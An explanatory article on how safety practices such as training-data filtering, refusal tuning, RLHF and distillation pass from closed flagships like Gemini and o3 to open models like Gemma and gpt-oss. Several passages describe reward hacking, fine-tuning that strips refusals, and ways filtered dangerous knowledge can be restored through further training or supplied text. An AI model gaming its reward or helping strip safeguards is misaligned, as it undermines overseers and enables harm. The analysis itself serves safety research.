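# How safety practices pass from closed flagship AI models to the open models built from them

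## What does an open model take from the closed model it is based on?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Several leading AI developers keep the weights of their largest models to themselves and give access only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. These large closed models are the developers' flagships. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and change them.

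Some developers make both closed and open models. Google offers its closed Gemini models through its products and publishes smaller open-weight models called Gemma. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, using methods from its closed reasoning models. Gemma and gpt-oss are open derivatives, meaning that their developers made them with the research, data or methods of a flagship. The developers present them as inheriting the flagship's safety work too. How far this is true matters because open derivatives can be widely used. Gemma passed one billion downloads in August 2026, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026).

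### How developers make a language model, and where safety comes in

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, correcting the weights after each batch of predictions. *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on the first Gemma models, describes training the smaller model on 3 trillion tokens and the larger on 6 trillion, mostly English web pages, mathematics and code. Safety work starts before pre-training, with a pre-training filter, which is a rule or classifier that removes harmful or private material from the text.

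A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. Instruction tuning improves it by training it further on example requests paired with good answers. Developers can include answers that refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty. They also remove bad examples; Mesnard and colleagues removed machine-written answers that were unsafe or toxic, or in which a model misstated its identity.

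The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score *r*. It estimates the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean 50 per cent and a two-point lead means about 88 per cent. The language model then writes its own answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters consistently mark down harmful answers, the reward model passes that preference on to the language model. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss to work through mathematics, science and coding problems in a written chain of thought before answering.

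Developers evaluate the model next, though in practice they test it throughout. They run standard question sets, ask people to attack the model (red teaming), and check for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Depending on the results, they may train the model further or delay its release.

Open and closed models differ in how they are deployed. A developer that runs a closed flagship on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for abuse and cut off users. These system-level safeguards operate outside the model. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights for other people to run, so it can't apply these safeguards to their copies.

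### The Gemma and gpt-oss lineages

Gemma has reached its fourth generation. Google's changelog, *Gemma releases* (2024), covers the first two, and TechTarget records a small late addition to the second. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemma 3 as ’world’s best single-accelerator model’* (2025) covers the third. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced the fourth to Google's cloud customers on the day it was released. Two months later, Google added a fifth size, announced in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026). OpenAI has released gpt-oss only once so far, and documented it in a model card and a launch post.

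| Release | Date | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Closed models the developer names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 21 February 2024 | 2, 7 | Gemini |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 (2B: 31 July) | 2, 9, 27 | Gemini |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | Gemini 2.0 |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 21, 117 | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 (12B: 3 June) | 2.3, 4.5, 12, 26, 31 | Gemini 3 |

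A model's parameters are its weights. Both gpt-oss models and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights on each token. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. The sizes given for the two smallest Gemma 4 models are "effective" sizes, and their full files contain about 5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

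Gemma 4 and gpt-oss appear to be the latest main models in their lineages as of December 2026. Google DeepMind's documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still featured Gemma 4 in late November. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes the company's newest specialised model, which is built on Gemma 4 and predicts how cells respond to drugs. OpenAI listed nine releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026 and described none of them as open-weight. It has produced one offshoot of gpt-oss. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presents versions of both gpt-oss models fine-tuned (trained further for a narrower job) to judge whether a text breaks a written policy. They are an open counterpart to a tool that OpenAI runs internally around its closed models.

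Developers publicly describe in broad terms what their open models take from their closed ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page calls the family "built from the same technology that powers our Gemini models", and Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, credits the "same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) credits "techniques informed by OpenAI's most advanced internal models, including o3". "Technology" and "techniques" could cover almost anything. The technical documents are more specific. Mesnard and colleagues list "code, data, architecture, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and evaluations".

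### The routes of inheritance

A developer can reuse its written policies and training recipe (the order of the stages, the methods and the settings) for an open model. OpenAI reports that post-training for gpt-oss, which covers everything after pre-training, was similar to that for o4-mini. It had a supervised stage followed by a large reinforcement learning stage, and the same goal of matching the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. Google holds Gemma 4 to company-wide safety policies. These prohibit sexual material involving children, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal, Algayres and colleagues, 2026). Processes described as similar can still differ in substance. Mesnard and colleagues trained their reward model "similarly to Gemini" but optimised against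 it with what they called a novel algorithm.

An open model can also take data and filters from the closed model. The most exact claim of inheritance in either lineage is in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which says that OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training text for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material with the same classifiers it had used for GPT-4o. Google's claim about data is less exact. The first Gemma was trained on text alone, mostly English, while Gemini is multimodal and multilingual, so the two training sets cannot have been the same.

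Distillation is the most direct way for an open model to take on a closed model's behaviour. One model, the student, trains to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. In the simpler version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. In the richer version, the student also trains on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. Suppose that, given a harmful request, the teacher assigns a 90 per cent probability to starting its reply with "Sorry" and 10 per cent to "Sure". A written example contains only the word the teacher produced, while distillation on probabilities uses the whole 90–10 split. Training then minimises −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student), summed over all possible tokens, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student can therefore pick up habits, including bad ones, that nobody wrote down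 as a rule.

Developers' own accounts don't always make clear how much of this happened in a given model. Mesnard and colleagues used machine-written examples in instruction tuning but don't identify the model that wrote them. El Abd and colleagues describe Gemma 4's pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's and name no teacher model. OpenAI's description of gpt-oss's training mentions filters and techniques but no teacher.

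A flagship can also influence an open model by judging answers during its development, without supplying any training text. To choose Gemma's instruction-tuning data, Mesnard and colleagues had a "larger, high capability model" compare a test model's answers with a baseline's, on prompts that covered safety among other things. They used a large model as a judge again during RLHF, partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without answering well. They don't say which model they used. A developer could go further and reuse the flagship's reward model, but Mesnard and colleagues seem to have trained a new one on English-language preferences they collected from human raters.

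Finally, an open model can take its safety tests from the closed model. Mesnard and colleagues took most of their automated benchmark methods from Gemini, and El Abd and colleagues write that Gemma 4 underwent "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) makes a stronger claim about the first generation. It says Google held Gemma to a higher bar than its closed models, because fewer protections are available once weights are public. A test changes a model only if the developer acts on the result, so this route is less direct than the others.

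### Why the weights themselves stay behind

Safe behaviour resides in a model's weights, but copying them directly into an open model, which would seem the surest way to pass that behaviour on, works only if the two networks have the same dimensions. Dimensions vary between models. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma has 28 layers that pass along lists of 3,072 numbers, while gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and lists of 2,880. Engineers can cut a large network down to a smaller one and retrain what remains, but neither Google nor OpenAI describes doing that for these models. Both report separate training runs. Google used 4,096 of its own chips for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, and OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b.

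The other obstacle is that publishing a flagship's weights would give away the product and end the developer's ability to filter or withdraw it.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is the closest thing to a shared component. The first Gemma used a subset of Gemini's tokenizer, Gemma 4 uses the same one as Gemini, and OpenAI extended the tokenizer of GPT-4o and o4-mini for gpt-oss. A tokenizer contains no safety training, but sharing one makes distillation on probabilities simpler because the teacher and student models then assign probabilities to the same tokens.

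### Inherited practice and inherited behaviour

If the open model does not start from the flagship's weights, the developer has to train every safe behaviour into it from scratch, and the training may not work equally well on both models. It therefore helps to distinguish inherited practices from inherited behaviours. An inherited practice is a safety procedure that the developer used for the flagship and reused for the open derivative. An inherited behaviour is a safety property of the flagship that the open derivative also shows in testing. If a developer trains both models on the same 10,000 example refusals, and the flagship then refuses 98 of 100 new harmful requests while the open model refuses 85, the open model has inherited the practice fully but the behaviour only partly.

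The first Gemma release shows something like this in two models of different sizes. Mesnard and colleagues put both through the same post-training procedure, although the smaller had been pretrained on half as much text. On BBQ, a question set about social stereotypes, the 7-billion model handled 86 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly and the 2-billion model 59 per cent. The right answer to these questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. Some of that gap reflects lack of ability, since the smaller model managed only 54 per cent even when the text did contain the answer. But the two models finished close together when human raters compared the safety of their replies with those of Mistral 7B, an outside open model, with win rates of 63.5 per cent for the larger and 60.1 per cent for the smaller. Whether the procedure worked on the small model therefore depends a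 good deal on the measure.

Developers' statements often don't separate the safety practices applied to a model from how the model behaves. OpenAI writes that gpt-oss scores about as well as its leading closed models on the company's own safety benchmarks, and that developers who use it get "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models". The first claim is about behaviour on those benchmarks only, while the second could mean the same procedures, the same results or both. In its Gemma 4 launch post, Google says under a heading about trust and safety that the models go through the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary ones. Those protocols are a practice that has little to do with how a model answers a harmful request. El Abd and colleagues do address behaviour, reporting few policy violations in tests without safety filters, but they compare the results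 with those of earlier Gemma models, not Gemini.

### Losses at release and losses afterwards

Some of the flagship's protections are already missing when the open model is released. The open model may have learned safe behavior less well than the flagship did, and it comes without the systems around the flagship. Mesnard and colleagues note that filters can reduce toxic output and leaks of personal information when a model sits behind an API, and that Gemma lacks "this layer of defense". OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people will build the systems in which gpt-oss runs, and some of them will have to add protections that OpenAI's own products include.

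An open model can also lose safeguards after release, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them, which can weaken or remove refusals, deliberately or by accident. Google counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma by April 2026. Many serve ordinary purposes, such as a model for Bulgarian, but a variant with altered weights is no longer the model that Google tested. Mesnard and colleagues concede that they cannot prevent malicious fine-tuning, regardless of the terms of use, and they call the release irreversible. A developer that finds a flaw in its closed flagship can correct the one version that everybody uses. It can also publish a corrected open model, but the old copies keep working.

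A safety score measured at release can help identify habits that the open model never learned, but it doesn't measure how easily someone could train away the habits it did learn. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore supplemented its usual evaluations by fine-tuning the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and measuring how dangerous the result was.

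## Does the filtering of training data carry over?

A pre-training filter is one of the easier safety practices to reuse. It is applied to text before any weights exist, so it doesn't matter that the flagship and the open model have different dimensions. A developer that has built a filter for its flagship can run it again on the open model's training text. How much this improves safety depends on the new text, the filter's settings and whether filtering works at all.

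### How a pre-training filter works

The developer first decides what the model shouldn't learn from, such as private addresses or instructions for growing a pathogen, then searches for that material among hundreds of millions of documents. A rule, such as a list of banned words, is fast but crude. A classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, takes more compute but uses the whole text to estimate the probability that a document is unwanted. The developer sets a threshold and either deletes the documents that score above it or has another model rewrite them.

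*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a filter of this kind, which targets biology that could help someone make a weapon. The first stage looks for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. About 92 per cent of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A classifier can then judge the rest. With a threshold of 0.0105, at which a probability of about 1 per cent is enough to remove a document, the filter removed 4.96 per cent of the documents meant for the last phase of training. With a threshold of 0.5, it removed 2.02 per cent. A developer that says it reused a classifier but doesn't give the threshold has therefore left out something important.

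A low filtering threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several language models as judges of web pages. One of them gave an article about a student's motorised sunglasses a danger score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Even an accurate filter has limits. Most filters judge one document at a time, so they miss dangerous conclusions that a model could piece together from several innocent documents. Much of virology is also useful to both doctors and weapon makers, so the developer has to choose between removing medical knowledge and leaving in knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

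### What OpenAI and Google say they reused

The clearest case of an inherited filter is in gpt-oss, for which OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related material, chiefly to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The later training of gpt-oss mostly follows that of o3 and o4-mini, but GPT-4o is an older flagship. OpenAI also applied the filter to new data, a text-only collection focused on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A collection rich in science probably contains more borderline documents than ordinary web pages do, so the same classifier with the same settings could make more mistakes on it, or different ones.

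Google's claim was less specific to begin with and has since lost detail. For the first Gemma, Mesnard and colleagues removed "certain personal information" and used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text. They write that they filtered the data and measured its biases "in line with the Gemini approach", and they present this as one of several ways to make up for the lack of filters around the model. "In line with" could mean that they used the same classifiers or only that they had the same aims.

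*Gemma 2* (2024), the second generation's technical report, refers to "the same data filtering techniques as Gemma 1" and doesn't mention Gemini's. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath, Ferret, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) lists much the same aims and adds a step that makes low-quality documents rarer. El Abd and colleagues describe the filtering of Gemma 4's pre-training data in one sentence and a short passage on personal information, and don't say whether they used classifiers. To connect Gemma 4's filter with Gemini's, a reader has to work back through the three earlier Gemma reports, and only *Gemma 2* claims the same techniques as the report before it.

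None of these descriptions from Google mentions filtering out text about biological or chemical weapons, the target OpenAI names. They are so general, though, that Google may still remove such text. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers, including Google and OpenAI, had said about filtering by mid-2025 and found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders can therefore tell that filtering carried over in both lineages, but not how strong it was.

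### Memorisation and personal data

Google has tested whether Gemma repeats private information from its training text, something filtering should affect. Mesnard and colleagues sampled 10,000 documents from each part of the training data and gave the pre-trained model the first 50 tokens of each. If the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly, they counted the passage as memorised. They also counted near copies, with differences of up to 10 per cent, which raised the total by roughly half. They then checked the memorised passages with a Google tool that detects personal data.

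The tool found nothing in its most severe category and some material in the milder ones. Some of these were probably false alarms, because the tool matches patterns without considering context. Gemma memorised its training data at about the same rate as PaLM, an older Google model. But the comparison included only PaLM and its successor, PaLM 2, so it doesn't show whether Gemma protected private data as well as Gemini did.

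Later reports repeated the test until Gemma 4.

| Model | What Google likens the filtering or pre-training to | Personal data in memorised text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemini's approach to filtering | Some, none of it in the most severe category |
| Gemma 2 | The first Gemma's filtering techniques | 0.00026 per cent of memorised data, none of it in the most severe category |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma 2's pre-training recipe | None detected |
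| Gemma 4 | Gemma 3's pre-training | No result in the technical report |

Kamath and colleagues found that every open Gemma 3 model memorised less than the closed Gemini models they tested. It's hard to credit the filter with this difference. The smallest Gemma 3 model memorised less than the others, so size may play a part. All the Gemma 3 models also learned from a teacher model's probabilities, which may discourage exact copying. The test also detects only copied passages, so it would miss a private fact that the model put into other words.

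### The public summaries of training data

European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemma 4 family, describes safety filtering "in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly". It says this may involve removing pornographic or violent content and content that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material. The summary discloses more than the technical report about synthetic data. Google states that it used the Gemini 3 family to generate such data, so Gemma 4's training data included text written by the flagship models.

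The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, assessed Google's summary in August 2026 and found that it "differs only minimally" from the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The group gave the summary a C for transparency, with a score of 59.5 per cent. The transparency score for publicly available datasets was only 6.9 per cent, because Google had named broad sectors such as education and government where the form asks for a list of datasets.

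The two summaries could be nearly identical because Google prepared both models' data in the same way, or because it reused the wording. One passage in the Gemma 4 summary suggests reused wording, since it explains how web publishers can keep their pages out of Gemini's training and doesn't mention Gemma. The form is also coarse. A developer would tick the same box for a model trained on 2 billion tokens of text as for one trained on 9 trillion. The Gemma 4 summary gives no filtering threshold or share of documents removed, so two quite different filters could fit the same description. The similarity is therefore weak evidence of an inherited practice and almost no evidence of inherited behaviour.

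### Does removing text remove dangerous knowledge?

To measure what a filter achieved, researchers need to compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered text, which they can't do for a released model. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models for this comparison, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For another, they discarded every document with at least two terms from a word list, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training text and 9 per cent of the text for the last phase. For other versions, they used the classifier to restore some of the documents the word list had excluded.

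The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons project would need. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original set, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the strictly filtered one 35 per cent, where guessing would score 25. In a harder format, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered one 24 per cent, which is no better than chance.

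Filtering did little harm to general ability. The average across four general benchmarks fell from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent under the strict filter, but rose to 57.9 per cent in a version that used the classifier in the last phase of training. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The more important result for open models is that the filtered models resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. The researchers fine-tuned them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had targeted. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of those the team tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking,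 an alternative method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

The results are strong but cover a narrow case. The word list, the attack data and the test questions all come from the WMDP project, so the filter fitted the test better than a filter might fit real weapons knowledge. The models were also weaker than others of their size and had no instruction tuning. Gpt-oss-120b is much larger and more capable, and may be able to reconstruct more from the data a filter leaves in. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that the filter OpenAI reused does something that refusal training can't.

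### Does removing text remove harmful habits?

Removing data looks much less promising for harmful behaviour in general. Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM, a family of 1.7-billion-parameter models, on web text scored for harm. Two classifiers scored each page from 0 (harmless) to 5, and the higher score counted. Rather than only deleting harmful pages, the researchers had a language model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 to explain the harm they described. A page displaying a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons, and the team turned those dialogues into short pieces of moral education. Finally, they inserted a special warning tag at 5 per cent of positions in the unsafe text.

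The researchers then instruction-tuned every model on data that included refusals, after which almost no attack succeeded on any of them. To test how robust this resistance was, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and attacked them again.

| Pre-training text | Attack success rate after mathematics training (%) | Average on nine general benchmarks (%) |
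|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1 | Not given |
| Plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| Plus warning tags | About 8 | Not given |

Deleting everything suspicious made the model slightly less safe than leaving it all in. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The safety gains came from what they added, which had little effect on average ability, although the mathematics score fell from 7.0 to 4.7 per cent with the refusals and moral education. Their evidence on excessive refusals is mixed. The introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness, but a test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects showed none. The tags can also be used during text generation to drop continuations likely to lead to a tag, but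 anyone who runs open weights can skip that step.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from few documents, and a model not trained on them is unlikely to infer it. Propensities, such as a willingness to insult people or go along with harmful requests, don't depend on particular facts and can emerge from almost any text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested a filtered model from the SafeLM project, it wasn't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and the two studies differ in many other ways, including model size and the kind of attack.

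If the hypothesis is right, the effect of a reused filter depends on its purpose. OpenAI's filter for weapons-related material targets knowledge, which filtering seems to remove effectively. Most of what Google describes, such as reducing "unwanted or unsafe utterances", concerns propensities. Filtering may do little to change those, in which case Gemma's refusals would have to come mainly from its later training.

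### How removed knowledge can come back

Even where filtering works, it only keeps knowledge out of the weights at the start. The simplest way to supply that knowledge again is to put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a paper abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts.

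This weakness matters for gpt-oss because OpenAI trained it to search the web and open pages. A person with a search engine could find the same pages without the model, so the extra help may be limited. But the weakness is more serious for an open model than a closed one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model could connect it to a library of sensitive research for trusted users only. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control what anyone connects to the model, so the same filter can give the flagship more protection than it gives the open model.

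Further training is the slower way to restore the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and their own attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since producing the WMDP questions and documents reportedly cost more than $200,000. Nobody yet knows how much the need for good data would hinder a determined group with its own experts.

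A teacher model could also reintroduce filtered-out knowledge before release if it learned from less filtered text than the student. When the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, both models process only documents that passed the filter. This leaves few chances to pass on knowledge of a removed subject, though the teacher's predictions on related subjects could still carry some of it. Training on text the teacher writes is riskier because that text can state a removed fact outright. Google filters its instruction-tuning examples for unsafe answers, but a correct answer to a specialised biology question may not look unsafe.

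It is unclear how far this affects Gemma. *Gemma 2* describes the distillation of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and its phrase "target distillation from 27B to 9B" suggests that the teacher was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose data had gone through the same filter. Kamath and colleagues don't identify Gemma 3's teacher, and the Gemini 3 models that generated text for Gemma 4 had their own training data. The nearest evidence that O'Brien and colleagues cite is a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which distillation on filtered data suppressed an unwanted ability. Their student models had at most 500 million parameters, so the result doesn't show how much a teacher that had learned the removed material would pass on to a model of Gemma's size. A developer could measure this by training two students on the same filtered text, one with such a teacher and one with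 a teacher that hadn't learned the material.

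## How are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning reused in the open model?

Filtering seems to do little to change a model's habits, so an open model's refusals have to come mostly from post-training. Post-training is harder to reuse than a filter because the developer has to run it again on the open model's weights. The developer can still reuse the training materials, such as written policies, example answers, human preferences and reward models. Google and OpenAI both report training their open models with methods similar to those used for their flagships, but neither discloses much about the materials.

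### The first Gemma's recipe

Google began by training the first Gemma models on a mixture of example answers written by humans and machines. According to *Gemma*, Google chose the mixture through the contests described earlier, in which a larger model chose between a test model's answers and a baseline's. Separate sets of prompts covered instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. To bring the larger model's choices closer to human ones, Google used techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, rubrics and "constitutions", which are written lists of principles.

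Besides filtering out unsafe machine-written answers, Google included examples that hedge, decline to answer or point to the supplied text, and found that they improved factuality without harming other scores. This is one of the few tuning choices that Google traces to Gemini, its flagship model. But these refusals are meant to stop the model inventing facts, so a model trained on them may still answer dangerous questions, such as how to make a weapon.

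RLHF came next. Google fitted the reward model with the formula given earlier for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, which dates from 1952 and is called the Bradley–Terry model:

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model scores a polite refusal at 2.0 and a partly harmful answer to the same request at 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The predicted chance that a rater picks the refusal is then 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 per cent. The usual training penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. This is about 0.20 if the rater picked the refusal and 1.70 if the rater picked the other answer. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores.

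The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. The reward model therefore learns which answer raters preferred, not whether either answer was acceptable. If both answers are harmful, one is still ranked above the other, so the developer must make sure raters have safe answers to choose from.

Google trained the language model against these scores with a variant of the REINFORCE algorithm, adding a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model. Roughly, training maximises r − β × ln(p_new / p_old), where r is the answer's score, p_new and p_old are the answer's probabilities now and before RLHF, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, an answer that scores 2.0 but has become four times as likely counts as about 1.3. The penalty discourages odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. It also keeps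 the finished model close to what it learned from Gemma's own supervised examples, so a weakness in those examples can persist through RLHF.

All of this training, including the human preferences, used only English text, while Gemini's safety training also has to cover images, audio and other languages. Gemma's safety training included no refusals in Hindi, for example, so its response to a harmful request in Hindi had to generalise from English refusals. Google trained Gemma 2 on English examples and preferences too, although it noted that other developers were already adapting Gemma to new languages. One of them had tuned a version for 15 Indian languages.

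### Gemma 2's move to a teacher

Google kept the same two stages for Gemma 2 but relied much more on another model to write the responses. *Gemma 2* describes them as "predominantly synthetically generated by the teacher", which it identifies only as a larger model. Some of the prompts were users' questions from LMSYS-chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Google did not use the chatbots' answers from that collection.

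Off-policy distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. Google added on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. The difference matters when the student makes a mistake. A careful teacher may never begin a reply to a dangerous request with "Sure, here is how", so its answers contain no example of what to do after such a start. If the student writes those words itself, the teacher's probabilities can train it to stop and refuse. This does not establish how much safety a student learns this way in practice.

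The reward model also changed. It was about ten times the size of the model it was used to train, and Google focused it more on long conversations. If that ratio held for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the reward model had about 270 billion parameters, far more than any Gemma. The 27-billion model was also the largest Gemma 2, so a "larger model" used to teach it must have come from outside the Gemma 2 family. A Gemini model is the obvious candidate for both roles, but Google doesn't confirm this.

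Google also distilled the two smaller Gemma 2 models during pre-training, mainly to make them more capable. In a trial with a 2-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7 per cent. Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model on ordinary text, without a teacher. It then extended pre-training distillation to every size of Gemma 3.

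### How Gemma 3 learns from token probabilities

A teacher model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for Gemma 3 has about 262,000 entries. Storing all these probabilities for every position in trillions of tokens would take a vast amount of space. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google samples 256 tokens at each position, favouring those with higher teacher probabilities. It sets the target probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the sampled ones to add up to one.

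To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the sample has three tokens instead of 256. A training document contains the words "she poured the acid into the", and the teacher's probabilities for the next word are 60 per cent for "water", 25 per cent for "flask", 5 per cent for "beaker" and 10 per cent for everything else. If the sample contains the three named words, their probabilities add up to 90 per cent.

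| Next word | Teacher's probability | Target after rescaling | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.667 | 0.50 |
| flask | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.90 = 0.278 | 0.30 |
| beaker | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.056 | 0.10 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Using natural logarithms, the distillation formula given earlier gives the student a penalty of about 0.92 here. The penalty would fall to about 0.79 if the student's probabilities matched the targets. The student learns nothing about how the teacher ranked the words that were not sampled.

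Google uses a similar shortcut for its smaller closed models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes distilling the models of Flash size and below from a teacher, and storing only a limited number of the teacher's probabilities for each token. This is one of the closest matches in method between the two families, but it probably has little direct effect on refusals, because at this stage the student is learning to continue documents rather than answer requests.

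Google doesn't name the teacher, but one of its experiments suggests why it might choose a large one. When Google trained the same student with a small teacher and with a large one, the small teacher gave better results in short training runs and the large teacher did better in long ones. Gemma 3's training run was long, at up to 14 trillion tokens.

### Gemma 3's post-training and what Gemma 4 keeps

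Gemma 3's post-training starts with distillation from what Google calls a "large IT teacher", where IT stands for instruction-tuned. This teacher has already learned to answer requests rather than only continue documents, and has presumably learned when to refuse them. Training Gemma 3 to match the teacher's probabilities can pass on these habits.

Google then uses reinforcement learning based on improved versions of three published methods. It doesn't describe the improvements, but the original methods work as follows.

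BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, builds on the practice of generating several answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose a model answers a request safely half the time and the reward model always scores safe answers higher. The best of four attempts then has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, of being safe. Generating four answers to every request takes more computation, so BOND trains the model to produce answers of that quality on the first attempt. The same training makes harmful answers more likely if the reward model scores them higher.

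WARM, or weight-averaged reward models, addresses this weakness. The developer trains several reward models from the same starting point and averages their weights. One may have learned to favour long answers and another apologies. Averaging tends to weaken quirks that the reward models don't share, so the language model has fewer to exploit.

WARP (weight-averaged rewarded policies) applies the same idea to the language model. The developer runs reinforcement learning several times, merges the resulting models and moves the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting point. The final model keeps much of the improvement in reward and forgets less of its earlier training.

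Google drew Gemma 3's rewards from several sources, including human preferences, the results of running code and the known answers to mathematics problems. Google says the training aimed to minimise harmfulness and improve various skills. Of the sources it lists, only human preferences are obviously connected to harm. Gemma 3 also accepts images and covers more languages than its predecessors, but Google doesn't state which languages its safety examples covered or whether they included images.

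*Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's. The one significant difference is a thinking mode, in which Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google kept the filters for unsafe answers and personal information, and still includes examples that hedge or decline to answer. The report doesn't mention a teacher, a reward model or any of the three methods by name, so readers can only assume that "similar" covers them. In its public summary of training data, Google states that Gemma 4 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", so it doesn't start from Gemini's weights.

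### Safety training that Google describes only for Gemini

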